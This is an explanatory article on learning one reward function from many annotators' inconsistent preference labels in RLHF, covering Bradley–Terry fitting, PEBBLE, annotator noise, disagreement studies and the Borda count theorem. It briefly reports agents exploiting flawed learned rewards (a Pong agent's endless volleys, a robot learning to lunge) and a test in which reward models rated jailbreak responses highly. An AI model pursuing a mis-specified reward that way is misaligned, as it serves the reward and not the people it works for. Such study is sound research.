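# Learning One Reward Function from Many People's Inconsistent Preferences

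## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total of a number called the reward. For a board game, the programmer can write a formula for the reward, such as one point for a win and nothing for a loss, but it is unclear what the formula would be for a robot that has to clean a table. Preference-based reinforcement learning, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses human judgement instead. People compare pairs of examples showing the agent's behaviour, and a neural network called the reward model learns from their answers to give a number to any behaviour.

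Large tasks need more comparisons than one person can supply, so developers hire many people. These people make mistakes, contradict themselves and disagree with one another, but a standard agent maximises a single reward, so developers must learn one function from all their answers. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the framework does not specify whose preferences the agent should follow. They find that researchers mainly respond either by learning each person's preferences separately or, more often, by learning one model of the group's mean preference. The survey puts *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), by Xue, An and colleagues, under the single-function approach, as an attempt to stabilise one reward function against inconsistent labels using regularisation, a consistency constraint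 and an ensemble. A single function is still the default in robotics. According to *PrefMoE* (2026), existing methods typically fit one reward model to mixed labels, which implicitly assumes that the labels share one preference structure.

### From labels to rewards

At each time step the agent observes a state (for a simulated robot, say, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action. Its policy, usually another neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. A segment is a short stretch of these states and actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people, called annotators, pairs of segments as video clips one to two seconds long. Annotators took three to five seconds on average to answer. A preference label records whether the annotator judged the first segment better, the second better,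 or the two equally good. Annotators could also answer that they were unable to compare the clips, and Christiano and colleagues left those pairs out of the data.

The label is about a whole segment, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The usual bridge is addition. If the reward model gives $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ to the state and action at step $t$, the total for segment $A$ is

$$R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

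The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, then turns two totals into the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training consists of adjusting the network until these probabilities fit the labels. Write the label as a pair $(y_A, y_B)$, which is $(1, 0)$ if the annotator prefers $A$, $(0, 1)$ if the annotator prefers $B$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

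$$L = -\left[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right],$$

and the training procedure lowers the sum or average of this over all the labels.

Suppose segments $A$ and $B$ have three steps each. The reward model assigns the steps of $A$ rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which total 1.0, and the steps of $B$ rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3, which total 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers $A$ is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69. If the annotator prefers $A$, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the annotator prefers $B$, the loss is $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$. If the annotator reports a tie, the loss is 0.77, and training on the tie alone would move the two totals closer together.

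The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label moves the rewards. With respect to the difference $R(A) - R(B)$, the slope is $P(A \succ B) - y_A$. In the example, this is −0.31 for a label in favour of $A$ and +0.69 for a label in favour of $B$. The label that contradicts the current ranking therefore moves the rewards more than twice as strongly as the label that agrees with it. This lets the model correct its errors, but it also means that a mistaken label has the most effect where the model was right and confident.

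The formula also assumes that annotators often answer "wrongly" when two segments have similar rewards and almost never when the rewards are far apart. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, makes this assumption explicit and adds that the learner does not know the type or degree of an annotator's irrationality, and could therefore infer the preferences poorly.

Only differences in reward enter the formula. Add a constant $c$ to every reward and, for segments of $H$ steps, both totals rise by $Hc$:

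$$\left(R(A) + Hc\right) - \left(R(B) + Hc\right) = R(A) - R(B).$$

Adding $c = 10$ to every reward changes the totals in the example to 31.0 and 30.2, but the difference is still 0.8 and the probability still 0.69. The constant cancels because the segments have equal length, so no number of such comparisons can determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" for this reason, and normalize them to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before using them to train the agent. Doubling every reward, by contrast, raises the difference to 1.6 and the predicted probability to 0.83, although the ranking of the segments stays the same.

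Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward function undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well even when the data are infinite, and argue that this is harmless as long as all of them lead to the same result in use. An added constant meets that condition if every episode, meaning one run of the task, has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. If episodes can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for continuing and a negative one gives it a reason to stop. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks for a different reason, which is that the moment an episode ends can reveal information about the goal.

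### The training loop

So far this is ordinary supervised learning. It gets harder because the agent produces the segments, and the agent changes as the reward model does. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes a version of the loop that many later experiments build on. A fresh agent moves at random, and clips of random movement are hard to judge, so PEBBLE starts with a phase that needs no labels and rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first clips an annotator sees then show some variety. After that, the loop runs as follows.

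1. **Act.** The agent follows its current policy and stores every step, with the reward that the model gives it, in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. **Query.** At regular intervals the system picks pairs of segments and asks the annotator for preference labels. It can pick pairs at random, or prefer pairs whose predicted probability is close to one half, or pairs on which several reward models disagree.
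3. **Fit the reward model.** The system trains the reward model on the labels collected so far, with the cross-entropy loss above.
4. **Relabel.** The system recomputes the reward of every step in the replay buffer with the updated model.
5. **Improve the policy.** A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains the policy on random batches from the buffer, and the loop starts again.

Relabelling is needed because soft actor-critic reuses old experience. Without it, the policy would learn from a mixture of rewards, some from the current reward model and some from outdated versions. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these require far more interaction with the environment. Lee and colleagues tested the components by adding them one at a time on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. Relabelling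 improved performance substantially, and the exploration phase improved it further.

On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched an agent that trained directly on the true reward. The labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most earlier work also assumes a perfect teacher. Lee and colleagues ran some trials with human labels, but they provided those labels themselves, so PEBBLE's results are best read as showing how well the loop works when labels are consistent. Xue and colleagues later kept the loop but replaced the single teacher with a simulated team of imperfect ones.

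A reward error does more damage here than a similar error in a photo classifier, where a wrong prediction doesn't affect which photo comes next. Suppose the reward model assigns too much reward to a robot that lunges forward and falls. The policy learns to lunge. Most of the next segments are then lunges, so annotators mostly compare one lunge with another and rarely compare a lunge with a steady walk, which would expose the error. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms how errors in the learned reward affect the policy, then the behaviour the system queries next, and therefore the future training data.

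The loop can also correct errors in the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys. New labels would lower the reward for such behaviour, provided they are correct. Xue and colleagues argue that noisy or contradictory labels make the predicted rewards fluctuate severely, and that policy training amplifies the fluctuations. Relabelling offers no protection because it updates the stored rewards to match the latest reward model, so a batch of bad labels can change the reward of every step in the buffer at once.

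Developers of language models use the same loss to compare two responses to a prompt instead of two segments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model gives each response one number, and the difference between the numbers is the log odds that a human labeller prefers one response to the other. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this pairwise loss as part of the standard recipe.

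### Early safeguards against bad labels

Researchers have tried to steady the reward model since it was first used with deep neural networks. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, mostly with labels from contractors who had read a short description of each task. Because of early experiments, they modified the basic method in several ways, three of which are relevant to unreliable labels.

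The learned reward was the average output of an ensemble, normally of three reward models. Each model was trained on its own sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so no two had quite the same training data. Each model's outputs were normalised separately before averaging, because each model's zero point is arbitrary and a model with a wide spread of rewards would otherwise dominate the average.

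They also used L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, which discourages the network from fitting individual labels too closely. For each model they held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, and adjusted the strength of the penalty during training to keep the loss on these held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio is a sign that the network is memorising its training labels, including the wrong ones.

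The last modification concerns the annotator. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, on the ground that people have a constant rate of error that does not fall to zero even when one segment is far better. The predicted probability becomes

$$0.9 \cdot P(A \succ B) + 0.05.$$

This hardly matters in the worked example, where 0.69 becomes 0.67, but it matters a great deal when the prediction is confident. Suppose $A$ leads by 8 and the annotator chooses $B$ by mistake. Under the plain formula, that label has a probability of 0.0003 and a loss of 8.0. The slope is 1.00, so the label pulls on the rewards with almost the greatest force possible. Under the modified formula, the probability is 5%, the loss is 3.0 and the slope is 0.006, so the mistaken label barely shrinks a gap that was correct. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this error rate doesn't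 depend on the query. It doesn't depend on the person either, so careful and careless contractors are assigned the same rate.

The evidence for these safeguards is weaker than their later popularity might suggest. Christiano and colleagues ran experiments without the ensemble and without the L2 penalty, but did not report removing the 10% assumption. When they removed the ensemble, they also had to choose queries at random because there was no disagreement between models to guide the choice, so two things changed at once. All of these experiments used synthetic labels computed from the true reward, so they could not measure how well any safeguard handles human inconsistency.

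The runs with human labels, one per task, give a rough idea of the size of the problem. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling as possible causes, but they did not separate the effects of each. Their training data recorded each judgement as two segments and an answer, without the contractor's name, so the data could not be used to tell a mistake from a judgement made by a different standard.

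## Why people's labels are inconsistent

When two annotators give opposite labels to the same pair of segments, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from the robot. Pooled labels look the same in both cases. More labels or a more robust training method may recover a shared reward function that mistakes have obscured, but there may be no such function if the annotators want different things. For each kind of inconsistency, it therefore helps to ask whether one reward function could produce the labels that would remain if the noise were removed.

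### Noise around a shared standard

Some labels are inconsistent because of random error. An annotator who looks away during a clip or presses the wrong key will sometimes choose the worse segment, but over many labels, annotators still choose the better segment in most comparisons.

Labels can also be inconsistent because annotators differ in skill. Two annotators can rank every segment in the same order and differ only in how reliably they notice the better one. A common model of this multiplies the difference in reward by a number β, which is higher for more skilled annotators. If segment $A$ leads segment $B$ by 0.8, an annotator with β = 1 picks $A$ 69% of the time and an annotator with β = 5 picks it 98% of the time. A reward model trained only on the skilled annotator's labels would learn rewards five times as large as one trained only on the unskilled annotator's, but both would rank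 the segments in the same order.

A tie is not necessarily an error, since one reward function can give two segments nearly equal totals. People differ in how small a difference they will report, so one annotator may call a pair equal where another sees a slight advantage. On hard tasks in *B-Pref*, such as teaching a four-legged robot to walk, a simulated teacher that reported ties was more useful than one that always named the segment with the higher reward.

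Annotators may also judge short-sightedly, remembering the end of a clip better than its beginning. Suppose the true rewards for the three steps of segment $A$ are 1.0, 0 and 0, and those for segment $B$ are 0, 0 and 0.9. $A$ is better by 0.1. An annotator who gives each step only 0.8 times the weight of the step after it values $A$ at 0.64 and $B$ at 0.9, and prefers $B$ every time. Collecting more labels from this person only repeats the error. A single reward function explains these labels only when combined with the annotator's weights. A reward model that adds up all the steps equally can't reproduce them, because the same state and action would need one reward near the start of a clip and another near the end.

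Some annotators may consistently pick the worse segment, for instance because they misread the instructions. Their labels contain as much information as an expert's, and flipping them makes them fit the same reward function. But when labels are pooled, one such person alongside nine careful annotators produces the same 10% of wrong labels as ten people who each err one time in ten. Telling these situations apart requires a record of who gave which label, which is the starting point for estimating annotators' reliability.

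*PrefMoE* distinguishes disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within one annotator, who may label the same pair differently at different times. Whether one reward function can explain an annotator's inconsistency depends on its cause. Someone who prefers $A$ on seven days out of ten, with no pattern to the exceptions, has a weak preference, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent by giving $A$ a reward 0.85 higher than the alternative's. But if the person became stricter over the course of the week, each day's labels would fit a different reward function, and only a function that also took the date as an input could fit them all.

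### Consistent people, inconsistent majority

Labels can also be inconsistent because people want different things. Suppose three people watch three clips of a walking robot. The first ranks them $A$ over $B$ over $C$, the second $B$ over $C$ over $A$, and the third $C$ over $A$ over $B$. Nobody makes a mistake, and a separate reward function would fit each person perfectly, for example one that gives 2 to their favourite clip, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last. Their labels on the three possible pairs are as follows.

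| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ or $B$ | $A$ | $B$ | $A$ | $A$, 2 to 1 |
| $B$ or $C$ | $B$ | $B$ | $C$ | $B$, 2 to 1 |
| $C$ or $A$ | $A$ | $C$ | $C$ | $C$, 2 to 1 |

The majority prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$. To reproduce this, a single reward function would have to satisfy

$$R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A),$$

which is impossible, because it would make $R(A)$ greater than itself.

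The cycle can persist however many people label the clips. If 300 people held these three rankings in equal numbers, every vote would be 200 to 100. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle, even as an average across people. Under that model the odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 2 to 1 for $A$ over $B$ and 2 to 1 for $B$ over $C$ imply odds of 4 to 1 for $A$ over $C$. The model would therefore predict that 80% of people prefer $A$ to $C$, but only 33% do. Since each clip wins half of its comparisons and so has the same Borda count (a tally of pairwise wins), the best fit gives all three clips equal reward. Equal rewards imply indifference between the clips, although everyone in the group prefers some clips to others.

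Conflicting values can cause problems even when they don't form a cycle. If 60% of annotators want a fast walk and 40% want a smooth one, a single reward function can match the 60–40 split in the pooled labels by giving the fast walk a slightly higher reward. But this treats the minority's considered judgement as if it were error.

### The scripted annotators

Xue and colleagues tested their method on simulated annotators, using the choice rule from *B-Pref*. The simulation starts with the true reward $r$, which the environment supplies and the learner never sees. For a segment of $H$ steps, the annotator forms a weighted total

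$$R_\gamma(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

and chooses $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\gamma(A)}}{e^{\beta R_\gamma(A)} + e^{\beta R_\gamma(B)}}.$$

Two more parameters produce ties and mistakes. For each task, Xue and colleagues drew parameters for 100 annotators at random from the ranges below, and each label was equally likely to come from any of them.

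| Parameter | What it controls | Values sampled |
|---|---|---|
| β | How reliably the annotator picks the higher weighted total; 0 would mean coin-tossing, ∞ no randomness | ∞, 1 or 5 |
| γ | How much earlier steps count compared with later ones; 1 means equally | 0.8 to 1 |
| ε | The chance that the annotator's choice is flipped by mistake | 0 to 0.2 |
| δ | The largest difference in true total reward that the annotator reports as a tie | 0 to 0.2 |

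*B-Pref* applies these in a fixed order. The program first checks for a tie, using the unweighted totals. If there is none, it draws a choice from the formula and then flips that choice with probability ε. For example, an annotator from the middle of the ranges might have β = 5, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. Suppose the two segments from the previous section's example have true rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for $A$ and 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3 for $B$. The totals differ by 0.8, so this is not a tie. The weighted totals are 0.885 and 0.141, and the formula gives $A$ a probability of 98%. After possible flips, the annotator labels $A$ as better 88% of the time. With β = 1 and everything else unchanged, this falls to 64%.

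In Xue and colleagues' formula, the last step of a clip has full weight, and earlier steps have progressively less. At γ = 0.8, a step ten places before the end counts for about 11% as much as the last one. A low γ therefore emphasizes the end of the clip, though Xue and colleagues describe it as an emphasis on immediate rewards, which could suggest the start.

Xue and colleagues' simulation is harsher than earlier tests in some respects. It combines all four imperfections, while *B-Pref* changed one parameter at a time and still found that PEBBLE often performed poorly when the teacher flipped 10% of its answers or chose with β = 1. The simulation's average flip rate of 10% is also twice the 5% error rate that Christiano and colleagues allowed for.

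All 100 simulated annotators judge by the same true reward. They differ in attention, memory and precision, but not in what they want the robot to do. Xue and colleagues mention adversarial labels as part of the problem, but none of these annotators systematically reverses its preferences. Each has a flip rate of at most 20%, so it still leans towards the segment with the higher weighted total. Short-sightedness aside, the majority would rank any pair correctly if all the annotators labelled it. The test therefore covers noisy judgement but not conflicting values, despite the "diverse human preferences" in the title. The design has a practical reason, which is that a shared true reward lets Xue and colleagues score the trained agent objectively, without first having to decide whose reward to use.

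### How often people disagree

Some language-model datasets contain several people's labels for the same pair of responses, so their disagreement can be measured. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four different annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred each person's preference from the difference between the two scores. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which nobody held more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was considered significantly better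 by at least one annotator.

To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, sometimes assigning several causes to one pair. Verbosity was the most common cause, at 38% of pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts were a cause in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. That is plausible for a choice between a 50-word answer and a 350-word one, but they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators. A split among four people also cannot show whether each of them would give the same answer again.

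More recent datasets have similar rates of disagreement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts from a pool of 16 compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement varied by topic. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, but a model could exceed it. If the experts split two to one on every pair where they weren't unanimous, a model that always sided with the majority would match about 86% of the individual labels.

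In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the samples, two agreed on 53%, and each gave a different label on 8%. *SocialArena* calls this high consistency because three people guessing at random would all agree 6% of the time. Doing better than random guessing is a low standard for training data, and the annotators disagreed on 61% of the samples.

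### The same person asked twice

Asking people to label the same pairs twice can show how much of this disagreement comes from people contradicting their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% for the 46 pairs in which they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% for the 29 in which they had called it slightly better. These groups are small enough that the gap between them could be chance, but the overall figure is low for people judging answers to their own questions.

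Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions far more often. They asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. One study had 30 participants and the other had 82. Six scenarios appeared in every session, with the order of presentation varied. In the larger study, people chose the same patient about 99% of the time in scenarios where almost everyone agreed, but made their usual choice only 86% to 88% of the time in scenarios that divided the group. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions about 76% of the time.

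Accidental selections explain little of this instability. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and for the repeated scenarios they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. People were less consistent on decisions they found more difficult. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found the same association among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and concluded that the instability is not just random noise. The association is evidence against a constant error rate. It is less of a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that people will be least consistent when two options are close in value, and those are presumably the decisions people find difficult.

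A change in a person's standard would be harder to accommodate, and Boerstler and colleagues found some evidence of one. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session of a participant's answers, and the models made significantly different predictions. Participants may therefore have weighed the patients' features differently between sessions.

### Labels with no preference behind them

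Annotators may also label responses when they have no preference, whereas in the cases so far they had one, even if they reported it badly. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators do the same, and that developers should check whether a response expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

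An annotator's response can be one of four types. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across different wordings of the question. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for example confusion about what to rate. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

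Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as genuine. The 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of these inconsistent cases, not of all PRISM ratings. The ratings are also scores for single responses, and an annotator with no fixed idea of what 50 means may still compare two responses reliably.

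Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is skewed in one direction, in response to the objection that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and each item, could account for it. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful by 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

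A label that is a pure non-attitude reflects no underlying preference, so removing the noise leaves nothing for a reward function to explain. Annotators can also give stable labels while answering a different question from the one intended. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would give the same labels if asked again, so their disagreement would look like a conflict of values, even though clearer instructions might have removed it.

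Crowd labels for robot behaviour may contain any mixture of these problems. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed a method for learning one annotator's reward function from few comparisons. They tested it mainly on synthetic labels, roughly 5% to 15% of which were wrong. In an appendix, they also tested it and four alternatives on crowd-sourced human labels for 12 simulated control tasks. None of the five methods predicted the held-out labels well, and none did better with queries it selected than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd's preferences may cluster around several standards, which their methods would struggle to capture, but they did not test this.

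Random labeling errors could also make a model fit the pooled labels poorly. Log-likelihood measures how much probability a model gives to the labels people chose, and the best possible score is 0. If 30% of labels contradicted the true ranking at random, even a perfect model would average only −0.61 on new labels, compared with −0.69 for guessing. We therefore can't tell from a poor fit to pooled labels whether the annotators were careless or disagreed with each other.

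## What a single reward function learns from pooled labels

Assuming unlimited labels separates the effect of pooling from the effect of having too few labels. Any remaining gap between the learned reward function and what people want then comes from how the loss combines their answers.

### Shares instead of strengths

Take two options, $A$ and $B$, and let $p$ be the share of pooled labels that favour $A$. Write $d$ for the difference $R(A) - R(B)$ and $\sigma(d)$ for the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring $A$. For a single label, the slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus the label, so the average slope over all the labels is $\sigma(d) - p$. This is zero when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so the best fit is

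$$d = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

This result depends only on $p$. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer $A$ by 1 unit of utility (a number for how much an option is worth to someone) and 40% prefer $B$ by 10 units. If nobody makes mistakes, $p$ is 0.6 and the model scores $A$ 0.41 higher than $B$. Yet $B$ is worth 3.4 units more on average, since $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$. The fit would be the same if the minority preferred $B$ by 1,000 units.

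Annotators' mistakes can help here. If each annotator answers with Bradley–Terry errors based on their own utilities, the 60% pick $A$ only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak, and the 40% almost never pick it. $A$ then wins 44% of the labels, and the model scores $B$ 0.25 higher. This correction can fail when the majority's preference is stronger. If the majority preferred $A$ by 5 units instead of 1, $B$ would still be better by 1 unit on average, but the majority would make so few mistakes that $A$ would win almost 60% of the labels.

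No algorithm can solve this problem in general. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for error-free comparisons with two hypothetical populations. In the first, half the people value $B$ at 3 more than $A$ and half at 1 less, so $B$ is better on average. In the second, half value $B$ at 1 more and half at 3 less, so $A$ is better on average. Both populations split 50–50, so any algorithm receives the same data from each and must rank the options wrongly for at least one. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the problem remains when annotators make Bradley–Terry errors. Even with two annotators, two options and unlimited labels, every algorithm has some population for which its rewards are arbitrarily far from the average.

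### The Borda count theorem

With three or more options, the model has to fit many shares at once, and usually no set of rewards matches them all. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how the loss settles the conflict. Let $p(a, c)$ be the share of labels that favour $a$ over $c$. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share across all $m - 1$ other options,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m - 1} \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c).$$

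They prove that the fitted reward of $a$ is higher than that of $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any number to each option. The loss may include an L2 penalty on the rewards, $\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_a R(a)^2$. Without the penalty, the theorem holds only if a best fit exists, and none does if, for example, one option wins every comparison it appears in.

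The proof starts from the slope of the loss. At the best fit, the slope with respect to each option's reward is zero, which gives

$$\lambda R(a) + \sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\left(R(a) - R(c)\right) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count times $m - 1$. Suppose $a$ has a lower reward than $b$. Then $a$ has a lower penalty term and a lower predicted share against every third option. In the contest between the two, $a$'s predicted share is below one half and $b$'s is above. The left-hand side is therefore smaller for $a$ than for $b$, so $a$ has the lower Borda count. If the rewards are equal, the left-hand sides are equal, and so are the Borda counts. Together, these cases prove both directions of the theorem.

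Suppose three of five people rank $A$ over $B$ over $C$, and two rank $B$ over $C$ over $A$. Nobody makes mistakes and all pairs appear equally often.

| Option | Share against $A$ | Share against $B$ | Share against $C$ | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| $B$ | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| $C$ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The model ranks $B$ first, even though $A$ wins both of its contests and is most people's first choice. Minimizing the loss matches each option's average share of labels, but not its share in each contest. The fitted rewards imply that $A$ would win 42% of labels against $B$ and 78% against $C$, which average to 60%, the true share in both contests. For $B$, the predicted shares are 58% against $A$ and 82% against $C$, while the true shares are 40% and 100%. Both pairs average 70%.

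The majority ranking here is $A$, $B$, $C$, without the cycle we saw with the three clips in the previous section, and a reward function could easily reproduce it. But $B$ isn't obviously a bad choice, because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank $A$ last. Whether $B$ is better than $A$ depends on how strongly people prefer one to the other, which the labels don't record.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case where the Borda winner has a lower average utility than another option and also loses to it by majority vote. Option $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, $b$ is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6 for $a$, 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, and a majority agrees with this order on every pair. But 90% of people prefer $b$ to $c$, which gives $b$ a higher Borda count than $a$, so preference learning ranks $b$ first.

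The theorem can also be read person by person, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is the average, across people, of its percentile in each person's ranking. This in effect replaces each person's utilities with ranks before averaging, which flattens extreme likes and dislikes. That protects against a few people with extreme preferences, but it also hides a minority with an urgent need. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from richer families and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to give less information about the grant.

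The method works well when disagreement is only noise. If each person's utility for an option is the average utility plus independent random error with the same distribution for every option, the Borda ranking matches the average-utility ranking under a mild condition on the errors. Problems arise when people disagree more about some options than about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a synthetic test with options placed between 0 and 1. For options below 0.8, utility equaled the option's position, and above 0.8 it was either twice the position or zero, with equal chance. Average utility rises steadily along the whole line, but a standard model's learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, which drops sharply at 0.8.

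They also tested pooling on language-model data from Anthropic, in which people had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the other criterion, so that a model could not infer the criterion from the prompt. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The pooled model's rate fell between the other two, which fits the theory, although this experiment did not measure Borda counts directly.

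Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If two of the three people who favour $A$ in the five-person case claim to prefer $C$ to $B$, $B$'s Borda count falls from 70% to 50% and $A$ wins with 60%. Collecting more labels would not expose the lie, because the false ranking is as consistent as an honest one.

### Which pairs people compare

The theorem assumes that every pair is equally common, but PEBBLE and similar systems choose which pairs to show. If $w(a, c)$ is the frequency of a pair, the condition for the best fit without a penalty becomes

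$$\sum_{c \neq a} w(a, c)\left[\sigma\left(R(a) - R(c)\right) - p(a, c)\right] = 0.$$

The pairs that people compare most often now have the most influence on the fitted rewards. In the five-person case, with everyone's preferences unchanged and labels still plentiful, $A$ and $B$ tie when the pair $A$–$B$ appears twice as often as each of the other pairs, and $A$ leads when that pair appears more often still. When it appears four times as often, the fitted rewards are about 0 for $A$, −0.19 for $B$ and −1.48 for $C$.

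A system that prioritizes querying pairs with a predicted probability close to one half could easily produce this imbalance by accident. After equal sampling, the model predicts a 42% chance that $A$ is preferred to $B$, and its predictions for the other pairs are far from one half. The system would therefore mostly query $A$ against $B$, which could reverse their order. $B$ leads under equal sampling because everyone prefers it to $C$, an option that nobody ranks first.

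### Objections from social choice theory

Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Researchers have used it to criticise pooled reward learning, arguing that the result violates basic axioms, can give people much less utility than they could have had, and depends on how many near-copies of an option are in the data.

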